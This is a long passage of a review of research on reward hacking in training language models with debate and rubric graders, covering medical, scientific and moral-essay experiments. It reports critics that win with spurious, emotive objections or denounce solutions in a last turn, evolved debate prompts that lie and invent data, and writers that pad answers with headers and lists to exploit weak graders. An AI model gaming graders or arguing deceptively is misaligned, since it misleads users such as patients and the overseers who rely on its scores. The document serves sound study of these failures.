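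In preliminary runs, critiques had no length limit. They grew much longer, and the critics soon won on almost every problem because the grader favoured longer texts. According to Brown-Cohen and Kenton, accuracy then collapsed. A likely reason is that when the critic wins nearly every vote, good and bad solutions both score close to zero, so the scores give the writer little to learn from.

The team therefore set limits of 50, 100 or 150 words and deducted points for exceeding them. All three limits gave similar accuracy, though at 150 words the critic became more aggressive and sometimes dominated the game. Even 150 words may be too few for the critic to explain a subtle error, which the grader may then miss. The critic also has an advantage because it sees the solution before choosing its attack, while the writer has to prepare for every possible attack. Kenton and colleagues think the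 critic will probably learn to hack during debate training unless developers restrict the players.

They contrast their work with an experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), who used a similar game to train an open model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, on easier mathematics problems. The writer's accuracy rose there too, but the critic, whose reward depended only on rejection, learned to win with spurious objections. It condemned solutions in harsh, emotive language whether or not they contained a mistake, and the grader rejected more and more correct ones. In a longer version of the game, the critic first agreed with the solution and then denounced it in its last turn, when the writer could no longer reply.

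The writer improved even though its grader got worse, because right solutions only need to lose fewer votes than wrong ones, and a critic that lowers every score by a similar amount leaves their order unchanged. The two experiments agree on this, although Kenton and colleagues add that Wells's writer could already solve most of its problems at the start. They think Wells and colleagues therefore limited its private reasoning to 768 tokens, to leave room for improvement.

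Researchers disagree about whether the critic has to be trained. In the DeepMind team's preliminary runs, a fixed critic did no better than no critic, and the team concluded that the critic and the model it criticises must learn together. But the team also cites a best-of-*n* experiment in which adding a critic improved accuracy and optimising the critic added little. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested debate without training the debaters and found that it helped in three of five pairings on programming and visual puzzles. It helped only where the critic was better than the grader at telling right answers from wrong ones and the grader checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them.

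### When persuasion led judges to the truth

Earlier research on debate gave more reason for optimism about persuasion. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used the hard questions from QuALITY, the reading test in Wen's study. Two models that had read the story argued for opposite answers over three rounds, with at most 150 words per argument, and a judge who had not read it chose between them. Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they had only the question and the two answers. For model judges, the figures were 76% and 48%.

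Khan's team then made the debaters more persuasive, mostly by best-of-*n* sampling, in which a debater generated up to sixteen arguments and another model picked the most convincing. They measured persuasiveness by how often a debater won, whichever answer it had to defend. More persuasive debaters led judges to the right answer more often. Persuasiveness helped both sides, but it helped the side with the correct answer more.

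The same study tested a lone advocate, which argued for either the right or the wrong answer while the judge asked it questions. Human judges were right 78% of the time and model judges 54%. In this setup, making the advocate more persuasive made judges less accurate. A writer trained alone against a grader is much like this advocate, and the DeepMind runs without a critic had the same outcome. So the two studies conflict much less than the 2024 title suggests.

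The good result depends on several features of the set-up. The researchers assigned one answer to each debater, so both answers had a defender. A model writing an essay chooses its own thesis, and nobody argues for the opposite one unless the developer arranges it. The judge also couldn't see the story and had almost no basis for deciding alone, so the debaters had a lot to contribute. Both debaters could quote the story, so a tool could mark each quotation as verified or not. Khan and colleagues say that without this tool, a debater defending the wrong answer could invent a different story, and the judge would have no way to find out.

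Later work supports debate mainly under similar conditions. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained the debaters instead of selecting among their arguments, and judges became more accurate. But they also used QuALITY and assigned the sides. An earlier DeepMind study, *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), found more mixed results when the judge had the same information as the debaters. The kind of judge may matter as well. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) accounts for what judges believed before a debate, and reports that debate helped humans correct their judgments but did not help weaker AI models do so.

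### Evolving debate strategies

Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, go further and argue that rewarding persuasion can work better than rewarding truth. They evolved the model's prompts without changing its weights. They began with 35 short instructions in seven families, such as rational argument, flattery and deception, and tested them in QuALITY debates where the judge again could not see the story. In each of twenty generations, they dropped the worse half of each family and had a model write new variants of the rest. One version of the experiment selected instructions for winning debates, and the other selected pairs of instructions for helping the judge find the right answer.

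The team compared the judge's accuracy on the questions used during evolution with its accuracy on new ones. With the smallest model and three questions, accuracy on new questions was 11.67 points lower under the truth objective and 2.27 points higher under the persuasion objective, which gives the paper's headline difference of 13.94 points. The gap was smaller under the persuasion objective in ten of the twelve combinations of model size and question set.

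This is weaker evidence than it sounds. The truth objective selected strategies by their results on questions with known answers. With only three questions, some strategies will do well by luck and then lose accuracy on new ones. The persuasion objective never used the answers, so it could not overfit to them, and a gap near zero would be unsurprising even if the strategies had taught the model nothing about reasoning. With 100 questions, the difference was 0.6 points in favour of persuasion for the smallest model, 1.6 in favour of truth for the middle one and 3.2 in favour of persuasion for the largest. Reedi and colleagues also report that persuasion often matched or beat truth in accuracy on new questions, which is better evidence for it.

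But some of the winning strategies were dishonest. In a run with the smallest model, the rational strategies led at first, and the deceptive ones overtook them in the last two generations. The deceptive strategies had started from instructions such as "You lie" and "You invent data". Their later prompts advised the debater to present itself as the leading authority and claim a broad consensus. A philosophy grader could easily reward both tactics. Reedi's team concludes that developers should not optimise for persuasion alone.

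A mathematical problem has a right answer, so when a solution gets it wrong, a critic always has a real error to find. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, warned that debate might behave differently on ethical or ideological questions, and that some arguments might be too complex for a judge to follow. Kenton and colleagues raise a similar concern about subjective tasks, where a grader may find it harder to tell plausible arguments from sound ones. Their accuracy figures also cover only the final answer, so a solution that reached the right number by bad reasoning counted as a success, although the same reasoning would make a philosophy essay fail.

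For tasks without an answer key, Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest using a more powerful model as a stand-in for the truth while smaller models write and grade. Gao's team got its reference score in a similar way. But if the stronger model gives high scores to the same confident prose as the weaker one, the measurements won't detect the hacking they are meant to measure.

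## Rubric rewards in medicine and science

The DeepMind team could see its writer getting worse because every mathematics problem had a final answer to check. Patients' questions and requests to explain a field of research seldom have one. Developers who train on such questions mostly use weighted rubrics like those Gunjal and colleagues built. In 2026, several teams trained on such rubrics long enough to see the training score keep rising while a more trusted measure levelled off or fell.

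This can happen because the grader misreads the answer and credits a criterion it does not meet. It can also happen when the grader applies every criterion correctly but the rubric leaves out something that matters. A better grader should reduce misreading but cannot fix an incomplete rubric.

Most of the training rubrics in this research come from RubricHub, a large collection that models wrote. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reproduces one for a question about the usual age of children with nursemaid's elbow, a common injury in toddlers. Some of its sixteen criteria require the right ages, one to four years with a peak between two and three. Others require the exact phrase "ligament laxity", a section headed "Upper Age Limit", two technical names for the injury at least twice each, and a numbered list of three or more anatomical factors. Another requires a brief, direct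 statement. A parent needs about one sentence, but a grader could apply all sixteen criteria correctly and still prefer a padded page. No criterion deducts points for false statements.

### A weak grader under training

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, set out to measure misreading and omission separately. The team works at Scale AI and includes three of the people behind *Rubrics as Rewards*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, the same writer as in that study, on about 12,500 medical questions or about 19,800 scientific ones. One pair of runs kept GPT-4o-mini as the grader, and the other used GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger open model that costs much more to run.

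The reference score was the unanimous verdict of three frontier models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6). They graded the same answers on the same criteria with the same instructions, so any difference between the two scores had to come from the grader.

The panel's grades can be wrong. On a separate set of answers marked by medical and science experts, its members scored between 79 and 81 out of 100 on macro-F1, a measure of agreement that gives passes and fails equal weight. That is about as well as experts agree with one another. GPT-OSS-120B did equally well, and GPT-4o-mini scored only about four to six points lower. On the untrained writer's answers, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel on 83% of the medical criteria and 76% of the scientific ones, while GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92% in both subjects. Given these figures, a developer might well choose the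 cheaper grader.

Training made the difference between the two graders much larger. Every 25 steps, the team calculated what share, by weight, of the criteria the grader had just begun to credit all three panel members rejected. With GPT-4o-mini, the share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28% and did not grow. Some of the rise under the weak grader probably occurred because the writer ran out of easy real gains, so the grader's errors made up more of the newly credited criteria.

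But the answers also got worse. The team tested its medical writers on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. The score of the writer trained with GPT-4o-mini as grader rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277. (The paper puts this loss at 25% of the gain, but its table gives about 19%.) Under GPT-OSS-120B, the score reached 0.319 and stayed close to it. Larger writers, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, earned better reference scores but exploited GPT-4o-mini at the same growing rate.

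The team collected 53,447 cases in which the training grader gave credit and the whole panel refused it, and had GPT-5.4 describe the error in each. In 36%, the grader gave credit when the answer met only some parts of the criterion. In 35%, it credited a claim or a supporting reason that the answer never stated. In the other 29%, it accepted a related idea, or merely the right topic, in place of the specific claim. The grader's instructions told it to reject a criterion if any part was missing. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, in nearly the same proportions, so a stronger grader seems to make the same kinds of mistakes, but less often.

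Yang and colleagues, also mostly at Scale AI, found a steeper fall with a newer writer, Qwen3-8B. GPT-4o-mini was again the grader, and the reference grader was Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs twenty times as much. Every 20 steps, both graded the writer's answers to questions from benchmarks outside the training set. On HealthBench-Hard, the difficult part of HealthBench, the reference score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's score for the same answers climbed to 72%. The gap widened from 29% to as much as 44%. On ResearchQA, a set of questions about scientific research, the reference score fell 22 points, from a peak of about 67% to 46%. By then, GPT-4o-mini was scoring answers to the training questions at 98% for the writer trained on medicine and 95% for the one trained on science.

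A grader that is too generous by a constant amount cannot produce this pattern, though the team acknowledges that a reference grader whose errors change with the writer's style could. The decline still appears to be real, because late in training the answers consisted largely of repeated headers and placeholder lists, and every answer to the science questions ran to the length limit.

### Planting a bias on purpose

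In both studies, the evidence for misreading is that one model disagrees with others. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built the fault into the grader instead, so that they knew what it was. One model scored each answer against its rubric in the normal way. A second one checked for a single arbitrary feature, and the two results went into one formula:

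*training score = ordinary score + 0.5 × b*

Here *b* is 1 if the answer has the feature and 0 if it doesn't. The four features were particular words, phrases of blessing, praise for the answer itself and a particular layout. The team trained a small writer model, Qwen3-4B, on medical questions and on following instructions, with one run for each feature on each task, eight in total.

Six of the runs ended in reward hacking. The writer never took up blessings when following instructions, or the special layout in medicine. The team guesses that these features were so rare there that the writer would have needed many more steps to come across them. The timing of hacking varied a lot. The team dated it from the step when the bonus had visibly separated the two scores and the feature had become common among high-scoring answers. Blessings took over the medical answers by step 68, while self-praise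 took 460 steps in medicine and 478 in instruction-following.

To explain the difference, the team looked at the first 60 steps, before any hacking, and compared the odds of a feature appearing in a good answer with its odds of appearing in a poor one. The ratio was close to 1 for the features that the writer exploited early and between 0.5 and 0.6 for self-praise. If a feature already tends to occur in good answers, rewarding those answers makes it more common, which gives the writer many chances to discover the bonus. Six runs are a small sample, but the order did not change when the team varied the size of the bonus.

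Hacking made the writer less capable. Ordinary rubric training raised its HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with the self-praise bonus lowered it from 42.8 to 36.1. The writer also got worse at a general writing test, scoring 4.5 before training, 4.1 after ordinary training, and 3.3 after training with the bonus.

The team then built a detector, a language model with tools for searching and counting. It could read the questions, answers, rubrics and total scores from a whole run, but not the bonus. It compared early answers with late ones, guessed which habit was growing, measured it and narrowed down when it had taken off. The best version's estimates for the six runs were off by 120 steps in total, 82 of them in one run. Two simpler monitors that judged each step in isolation detected no hacking in three of the six runs. The comparison covers only runs in which hacking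 took place, so it does not measure false alarms. Bad inferences would also be much harder to count than blessings.

### Stopping early and hiding criteria

Mahmoud and colleagues found a way to tell when to stop training without any outside grader. At regular intervals they showed the writer the question and the rubric and had it write ten answers. They measured how much less probable those answers would have been if it had seen only the question. This difference shrinks as the writer learns to meet the rubric without seeing it. With GPT-4o-mini as grader, the difference stopped shrinking in the middle of training, within 100 steps of the reference score's peak, while the training score kept rising almost to the end.

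A method like this would suit philosophy because it needs no answer key, but it measures the writer only against the rubric, so it cannot reveal anything the rubric omits. Oddly, the untrained writer earned a reference score of 0.75 when it could see the medical rubric, while training under GPT-4o-mini never got it above 0.38 without the rubric in view. The writer apparently knew much of the content already but had trouble guessing which parts the hidden criteria would cover, which would give it a good reason to mention everything.

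Yang and colleagues tried to make the tricks themselves less rewarding. Their method, rubric dropout, leaves out a random selection of criteria at every training step and computes the reward from the rest. It keeps at least three criteria and scores all sixteen drafts for a question on the same ones, because GRPO compares the drafts with one another. A writer that has learned to satisfy "well-organized" with a bulleted summary gets no reward for it when that criterion is left out. Tests still use the full rubric.

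If the software drops each criterion with probability *f*, a draft's lead over the rest of its group is multiplied by 1 − *f* on average. This factor is the same for every draft, so GRPO's rescaling removes it. The average target stays the same, and only the noise changes. Suppose draft A leads its group by four points on one criterion, and draft B leads by one point on each of four criteria. With half the criteria missing, both lead by two points on average. But A's lead is 4 or 0, each half the time, while B's disappears only once in sixteen steps. Training therefore gets a steadier signal from broad improvements than from a trick that works on only one criterion. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition, not an established mechanism.

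Dropping half the criteria had a modest effect. For the largest writer, it raised the average reference score late in training from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science. Peak scores were about the same with and without dropout. In science, the score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 without dropout.

Nearly every figure rests on one training run, and the few repeated runs raise doubts. For the 4-billion-parameter medical writer, dropout raised the score from 23.2% to 26.2% in the main results, but a second run with the same settings scored 23.1%. The science results are larger and more believable. A refinement that drops near-duplicate criteria together did better than ordinary dropout in all six reported comparisons. But in the one setting with repeated runs, the reported comparison uses the later pair, and ordinary dropout was ahead in the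 earlier pair.

Dropout can only make a misreading less profitable. It hides criteria at random and never adds one, so whatever the rubric omits stays omitted.

### What the rubric leaves out

Up to this point a better grader looks like most of the answer. When GPT-OSS-120B did the grading, the training score and the panel's score stayed close together. Mahmoud and colleagues then had the three panel models compare the trained medical writer's answers with the untrained writer's. With the rubric in front of them, they preferred the trained writer on 85.8% of questions. Without it, they preferred the untrained writer on 78.4%. They also rated the answers from 1 to 7:

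| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Only completeness improved, probably because of how the rubrics were weighted. About 90% of their weight went to criteria that reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a list, a disclaimer or a style of formatting. Less than 9% went to criteria that check whether claims are true or forbid something. The writer met 27.6% of the first kind before training and 42.5% afterwards, but did slightly worse on the second kind. Its answers nearly tripled in length and made more claims, including more false ones. Mahmoud and colleagues think this imbalance is hard to avoid, because whoever writes a rubric can list what a good answer should mention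 but not every way an answer can mislead. They present the link between the weighting and the results as a correlation, since they did not train on a rebalanced rubric.

The instructions for the comparison without the rubric were not neutral, however. They told the judges to count false claims and to score a response with many items and several mistakes below a shorter, fully accurate one. That standard is sensible for medical advice, but the two responses it describes nearly match those of the two writers. The 78.4% is best understood as how often the trained answers failed that standard.

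The writer trained under the strong grader improved by almost half on HealthBench's rubrics, but when the judges compared answers to HealthBench questions without a rubric, the trained answers were slightly worse overall. Things to mention make up 76% of HealthBench's rubrics by weight. A second rubric can therefore reveal a grader's misreadings but still leave out the same things as the first.

### Points that make up for one another

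*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a study of Qwen3 writers with 4 and 8 billion parameters, disputes part of this diagnosis. It blames the weighted sum, which lets easy points make up for a missed essential one, as in the boric acid example. When told "My baby has a fever", a writer trained on the sum replied with almost 11,000 characters and failed both criteria physicians had written for the case, one of which was not to bury the advice to seek care in verbose text.

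The team kept the physicians' criteria out of training and used them as the reference score, with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the judge. During training, the smaller writer's ordinary HealthBench score rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while its score on the physicians' criteria, which the team calls appropriateness, fell from 54.1 to 26.0.

The team found out why by editing the untrained writer's answers to 300 clinical cases and recording how the reward changed. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. A writer could therefore do both and end up with a higher reward.

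The team's remedy, ProRubric, has a model sort the criteria into two to five groups before training, such as ruling out danger and deciding where the patient should go. A group earns its weight only if the answer meets every criterion in it:

*score = (total weight of the groups the answer fully meets) ÷ (total weight of all groups)*

If a rubric has ten criteria of equal weight and four concern urgency, an answer that misses only one of those four scores 0.9 when the criteria are summed and 0.6 when they are grouped. The model that groups the criteria also rewrites each group as a short description ending in a failure clause. The clause names an error, such as delaying urgent care, that loses all credit for the group whatever else the answer contains. These clauses cover some of what the original rubric omitted.

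With ProRubric, appropriateness ended at 36.8 instead of 26.0, and the ordinary score rose to 35.0. This recovered more than a third of the loss but left the writer well below where it began. Answers still ran to 9,800 characters, up from 3,000 before training, because points from different groups still add up. Training on the summed points with answers 42% shorter recovered almost nothing, so length alone does not explain the loss.

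Two of the comparisons make the remedy look less special. In one, the grader read the original checklist and gave a single mark from 1 to 10, the approach that had also worked best for Gunjal and colleagues. This scored 36.7 in medicine, practically the same as ProRubric, but did much worse in science. In the other, the team trained the writer to imitate high-scoring answers supplied by RubricHub, with no reinforcement learning and so no rewards from a grader. This writer reached 66.3 on appropriateness, above its starting point, and did at least as well on the ordinary score. It fell by more than five points on two tests of medical and scientific knowledge, but it still gave the best medical answers in the study.

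Changing how the points add up while keeping the criteria word for word recovered about a third of the loss, so the summing causes part of the damage. The rest could still come from omission or misreading, and the study has evidence of misreading. After training, on nearly half of the physicians' criteria, a judge from the training grader's model family accepted answers that DeepSeek-V4-Pro rejected, up from about a quarter.

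### Attacking the rubric before training

An omission in a rubric is easier to fix if someone finds it before the writer does, and *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to look for one. An attacking model tries to write a bad answer that satisfies every criterion. If the grader gives it full marks, a separate judge checks that the defect is real and serious. A repairing model then revises the rubric, and the revision is kept only if the bad answer now loses marks and a reviewing model finds the other criteria intact. This repeats for up to seven rounds. In one example, the rubric for a question about the capital of France checked only that the answer named Paris, so an answer that placed Paris in Asia got full marks.

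The team tested the rubrics on pairs of answers in which one was known to be better. Rubrics written in one go ranked 70.1% of the pairs correctly, compared with 74.0% for the best rival method and 77.1% for the repaired rubrics. When the attacker only described possible defects without writing a bad answer, accuracy dropped to 71.7%. Trying to cheat a rubric seems to reveal its weaknesses better than just thinking about them. The repaired rubrics were hardly longer than the originals, so the gain did not come from adding criteria.

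Training on the repaired rubrics also improved the writers, by varying amounts. On one standard test that corrects for length, the weakest of three writers rose from 15.6% to 24.3% with repaired rubrics and to 18.2% with rubrics written in one go. The strongest rose from 40.0% to 42.4% with repaired rubrics and to 41.7% with the others. GPT-4.1 judged all these results. The method depends on a judge that can recognise the defect, and the team warns that this judge's mistakes can end up in the rubric.

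A writer may find faults that no attacker thought of, and a rubric fixed in advance can miss habits that appear only as the writer changes. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore suggest updating the rubric during training, and they point to earlier work that does so by comparing pairs of the writer's answers.

### Writing, and a rubric for a philosophy paper

Rubric training does not always make answers worse. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also covers models trained for science, dialogue and general writing, and measures appropriateness in each. With the ordinary weighted sum as the reward, appropriateness fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in writing. Two judging models that saw no rubric preferred the trained writing model's pieces in nearly every pair. On WritingBench, a general writing test, the score rose from 49.2 to 64.6, and to 67.1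 with ProRubric.

This is the most encouraging result for anyone who wants to train a model on essays, but the team doesn't know why writing improved. The team suggests that the writer may have worked extra material into the piece instead of appending it. All the judges of writing were models, and most creative or general writing makes few claims that a judge could find wrong. A philosophy paper also needs good prose, but its central argument can fail, just as a medical answer can fail by not sending a sick baby to hospital.

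A rubric for such a paper would probably begin with things to include. Following Pryor's advice to students, it might ask for a clear thesis, definitions of the key terms, a fair statement of an opposing view, an objection and a reply. These criteria are reasonable, and they are the same kind that received 90% of the weight in the medical rubrics. The faults that ruin papers are harder to list in advance. A word may change its meaning between two premises, the conclusion may claim more than the argument supports, or the reply may answer a weaker objection than the one the paper stated.

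Graders would probably misread philosophy in similar ways. The criterion "Raises the strongest objection and explains why it fails" has at least three parts, and a weak grader may accept any objection followed by a confident paragraph. Experienced readers of philosophy charitably fill in missing steps, and one of the graders' most common mistakes was crediting a step that the author never wrote. Wang and colleagues' result about timing is also worrying, because a writer finds a trick sooner if good answers already contain it, and good philosophy papers are full of objections, replies and careful qualifications.

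The weighted sum seems especially unsuitable for philosophy. A paper with a broken main inference should not get most of the marks just because its definitions and literature summary are good. Grouping the criteria for the main argument, so that they count only if all of them hold, would be closer to how philosophers mark. It would also depend more on the grader's ability to tell whether the inference works. In science, where the criteria asked for real derivations, grouping the original criteria without rewording them recovered little.

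The medical studies detected the collapse in appropriateness because physicians had written criteria that the training rubric did not contain. To run the same check, a philosophy lab would have to pay philosophers to write their own criteria for a few hundred questions, then hide them from the writer, the grader and the model that generates the training rubrics.

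## Moral arguments graded by the model that wrote them

None of the experiments so far trained a model on philosophy. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), by De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet of Google DeepMind, comes closest. They trained a small model to write essays about moral dilemmas and rewarded the essays that won a tournament of argument quality, which the model itself judged. They hoped that learning to argue well about moral questions would also teach the model to judge them well, but knew that it might learn only how good arguments sound.

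De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues had no independent criteria for the essays, such as the physicians' criteria used in the medical studies. They instead checked for better moral judgment with three public tests that don't involve writing essays.

### Dilemmas from four novels

If a dilemma has an easy compromise, a writer can win by proposing it. The team therefore wanted situations where a person has two duties and cannot fulfil both. A larger model, Gemma-4 31B, read four novels and extracted 185 candidates, with 88 from *Les Misérables*, 39 from *Pride and Prejudice*, 33 from *Moby-Dick* and 25 from *Crime and Punishment*.

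The larger model also translated each dilemma into logic, with a premise describing the situation and a formula for each duty. The team then ran Z3, a program that checks whether a set of logical statements can all be true together. A dilemma passed if the premise was compatible with each duty separately but not with both at once. Suppose a child is starving and her uncle has no legal way to get food. One duty requires him to steal bread if she is starving, and the other forbids stealing it. He can fulfil either duty but not both, so the dilemma passes. Of the 185 candidates, 156 passed.

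The starving child example comes from the instructions given to the larger model, but is corrected here. The published version also lists the theft as a fact in the premise, which makes the duty not to steal impossible to fulfil from the start, so the example would fail the team's own test.

The solver checks only the translation of the novel, which treats both duties as absolute and cannot represent that a child's life matters more than a baker's window. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues acknowledge this and say that the grader is left to resolve the dilemma. Deciding which duty should give way is usually the hard part of moral philosophy, and here the grader's opinion was the only check on that decision.

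The team then paired each dilemma with five ethical theories, which made 780 prompts:

- Kantian ethics, which judges acts by principles that everyone could follow
- utilitarianism, which judges them by their effects on overall well-being
- virtue ethics, which asks what a person of good character would do
- care ethics, which starts from people's responsibilities to those who depend on them
- social contract theory, which asks what rules people could agree to live under

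Each prompt gave the writer the role of a scholar of one theory, who had to resolve the dilemma strictly through that theory and make a clear recommendation. The writer therefore never had to choose a theory or defend one against its rivals, which philosophers often have to do in their papers.

### A tournament of eight essays

The writer was Gemma-4 E4B, which has about 4.5 billion effective parameters. For each prompt, it wrote eight answers, each with private reasoning and a visible essay. The same model, given different instructions, then compared the essays in pairs. It judged each of the 28 pairs twice, with the order reversed the second time. If the winner changed, the software recorded a tie.

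The grader's instructions contained fifteen questions from a taxonomy that Wachsmuth and colleagues published in 2017. *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (2026) explains the taxonomy's three parts. Logical quality depends on whether the premises are acceptable, relevant and sufficient for the conclusion. Rhetorical quality is how well an argument persuades its audience, and dialectical quality is how far it helps to resolve a disagreement. Six of the fifteen questions concern rhetoric, including whether the essay makes a successful emotional appeal and whether it makes its author seem credible. Four concern logic, four concern dialectic, and the last is about overall quality.

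The grader reasoned through all fifteen and gave four verdicts, one for each part and one overall. Only the overall verdict affected the reward. The grader was therefore told to look for persuasiveness, among other things, so a more persuasive essay was not evidence that the writer had found a loophole.

To turn the results into scores, the team estimated a strength *s* for each essay, using a formula that allows for ties:

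*P(essay i beats essay j) = e^(sᵢ) ÷ (e^(sᵢ) + ν·e^(sⱼ))*

*ν* is greater than 1, which leaves some probability for a tie. If *ν* were 1.5, two equally strong essays would each win 40% of the time and tie the other 20%. The team then deducted points from essays longer than others in the group and compared each essay's adjusted score with the average of the other seven. It left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation because that step gives too much influence to groups of nearly identical essays.

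The team also excluded the private reasoning from the update, a technique called masking. Developers want to read a model's reasoning for signs of trouble, and rewarding the reasoning directly might teach the model to make it look good. Training went through the prompts twice, in 48 steps.

Tournament scores cannot show whether the essays improved, because they only rank the eight essays against each other and the team had no reference score for the essays.

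### How well the grader agreed with people

Before relying on the grader, the team tested it on 15,000 pairs of short arguments that people had already rated. The ratings came from *A Large-scale Dataset for Argument Quality Ranking* (Gretz, Friedman and colleagues, 2019), for which crowd workers said whether they would recommend each argument to a friend for use "as is" in a speech, regardless of their own opinion. Ten workers rated each argument, and the more reliable workers' ratings counted for more in its score.

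The grader chose the same argument in both orders for about two thirds of the pairs. On those pairs, it agreed with the human ratings 78.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The 31-billion-parameter model, which the team tested for comparison, did hardly better at 80.4%, but it left only 10.7% of the pairs undecided. The small grader left 33.5% undecided, nearly all because its choice depended on which argument came first. Out of all the pairs, the small grader picked the higher-rated argument in both orders about 52% of the time.

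When the human scores were within 0.25 of each other on a scale from 0 to 1, the grader agreed with them only 55.0% of the time. This is weaker evidence against the grader than it seems, because Gretz and colleagues found that for such near-ties their own scores matched people's direct choice between two arguments only 66% of the time. When the gap was larger than 0.75, the grader agreed 93.3% of the time, but fewer than 1% of pairs in the original dataset differed that much.

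The human ratings are a weak standard for philosophy. The workers' average agreement with one another was 0.12, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Gretz and colleagues considered this acceptable for a subjective task. *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (2025) likewise says that people with different values and life experiences will disagree about which arguments are good, even on questions of logic.

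The arguments were also only 35 to 210 characters long. One that received the highest score read "racial profiling unfairly targets minorities and the poor", which is a reasonable claim, but it gives no argument. Low-scoring ones often had bad grammar. A grader could do well on this test by recognizing clear, forceful sentences, but the essays it would then have to judge averaged about 800 words at the start of training.

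The team also compared a model with three experts, whose agreement with the model fell within the range of their agreement with each other. But they checked only the 31-billion-parameter model, which never graded an essay in training. For the grader that set the rewards, only the comparison with crowd workers supports the paper's claim that its grader rates arguments like human annotators.

The small grader also left more pairs of human-written arguments undecided on logic than on rhetoric or dialectical quality, and its overall verdict agreed most often with its verdict on rhetoric. This suggests that it would reward style. On the writer's own essays, however, the overall verdict followed dialectical quality very closely, logic less closely and rhetoric least. This is somewhat reassuring, but the grader assigned these labels itself. One question it answers about dialectical quality is whether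 the audience would accept the argument's framing, and a model that favors firm recommendations could easily credit one with resolving the issue.

Training also changed the grader, because the grader and the writer were the same model. On pairs it decided both before and after training, its agreement with people stayed at about 82%. But the share of all pairs it left undecided rose from 33.5% to 47.3%. The model had become worse at judging which of two arguments was better without being influenced by their order.

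### More "must" and less "because"

The team counted 101 features of the essays, from bullet points to the depth of the grammar, and compared each essay from the second pass through the prompts with one from the first. This understates the total change, because the model was already in training when it wrote the first-pass essays. To separate real effects from chance, the team looked for features that moved in the same direction in all three training runs (the main run and two variations) and found 58.

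The largest changes were in words that express obligation. "Must" and "should" became 24% to 49% more common, depending on the assigned theory. "Because" became 22% to 29% less common under four of the theories and barely changed under social contract theory. Phrases such as "even if" became 30% to 50% less common, and "though" and "although" also declined. Sentences became shorter, and bullet points and bold type replaced headings and numbered lists.

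In a first-pass essay on the death penalty, the writer explained that a person has unconditional worth "because it is a rational agent". In its second-pass essay on the same dilemma, it wrote that "we must move beyond sentimentality or utilitarian calculus". Here the writer uses "must" to tell the reader how to think about the question, not to state a moral duty, and it dismisses two rival ways of thinking without giving a reason.

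Some of the changes are less worrying than they sound. After the team adjusted for essay length, the rise in "must" and "should" shrank from 1.01 standard deviations to 0.26. "May", "might" and "can" also became more common under every theory except Kant's, which is why De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues call the new style decisive rather than dogmatic. "Thus" became more common in most cases too, so the essays still drew inferences, though counting connectives doesn't measure the quality of those inferences.

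The reward seems to have caused most of these changes. Within each group of eight, essays with more words of obligation tended to win, and this was the strongest link with winning among the features that changed consistently. Half of those features had a clear link with the reward, and 82% of that half moved in the direction the reward favoured. This is only a correlation, so the essays that used "must" more often might also have been better argued. But the style changed in much the same way under all five theories. Kantian vocabulary even became less frequent in essays that were supposed to be Kantian, from 21.9 to 18.9 words per thousand, which suggests that the writer was not learning to use the theory more thoroughly.

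The essays also grew from 780 to 1,078 words, despite the length penalty. The penalty compared each essay only with the other seven in its group, so if all eight grew by 300 words, none lost any points. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues deny that the writer was lengthening essays to raise its score, and the evidence supports them, because once the penalty was applied, longer essays in a group no longer earned more than shorter ones. The growth was probably a side effect of the new style and of masking, which left the visible essay as the only text training could improve directly.

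### What happened to its moral judgment

The team compared the model's performance on three benchmarks before and after training. The team also tested the untrained model with four worked examples in its prompt, chosen either at random or to demonstrate the desired behaviour.

| Test | Before training | After training | Untrained, random examples | Untrained, selected examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
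| Verdict changes when the options swap places | 14.3% | 6.6% | 4.3% | 2.1% |
| Advice is indirect | 25.5% | 6.2% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| Sides with both parties to a conflict | 45.3% | 44.0% | 48.8% | 26.8% |
| Accepts the user's framing | 5.2% | 7.5% | 81.4% | 29.0% |
| Picks the right moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% | – | – |

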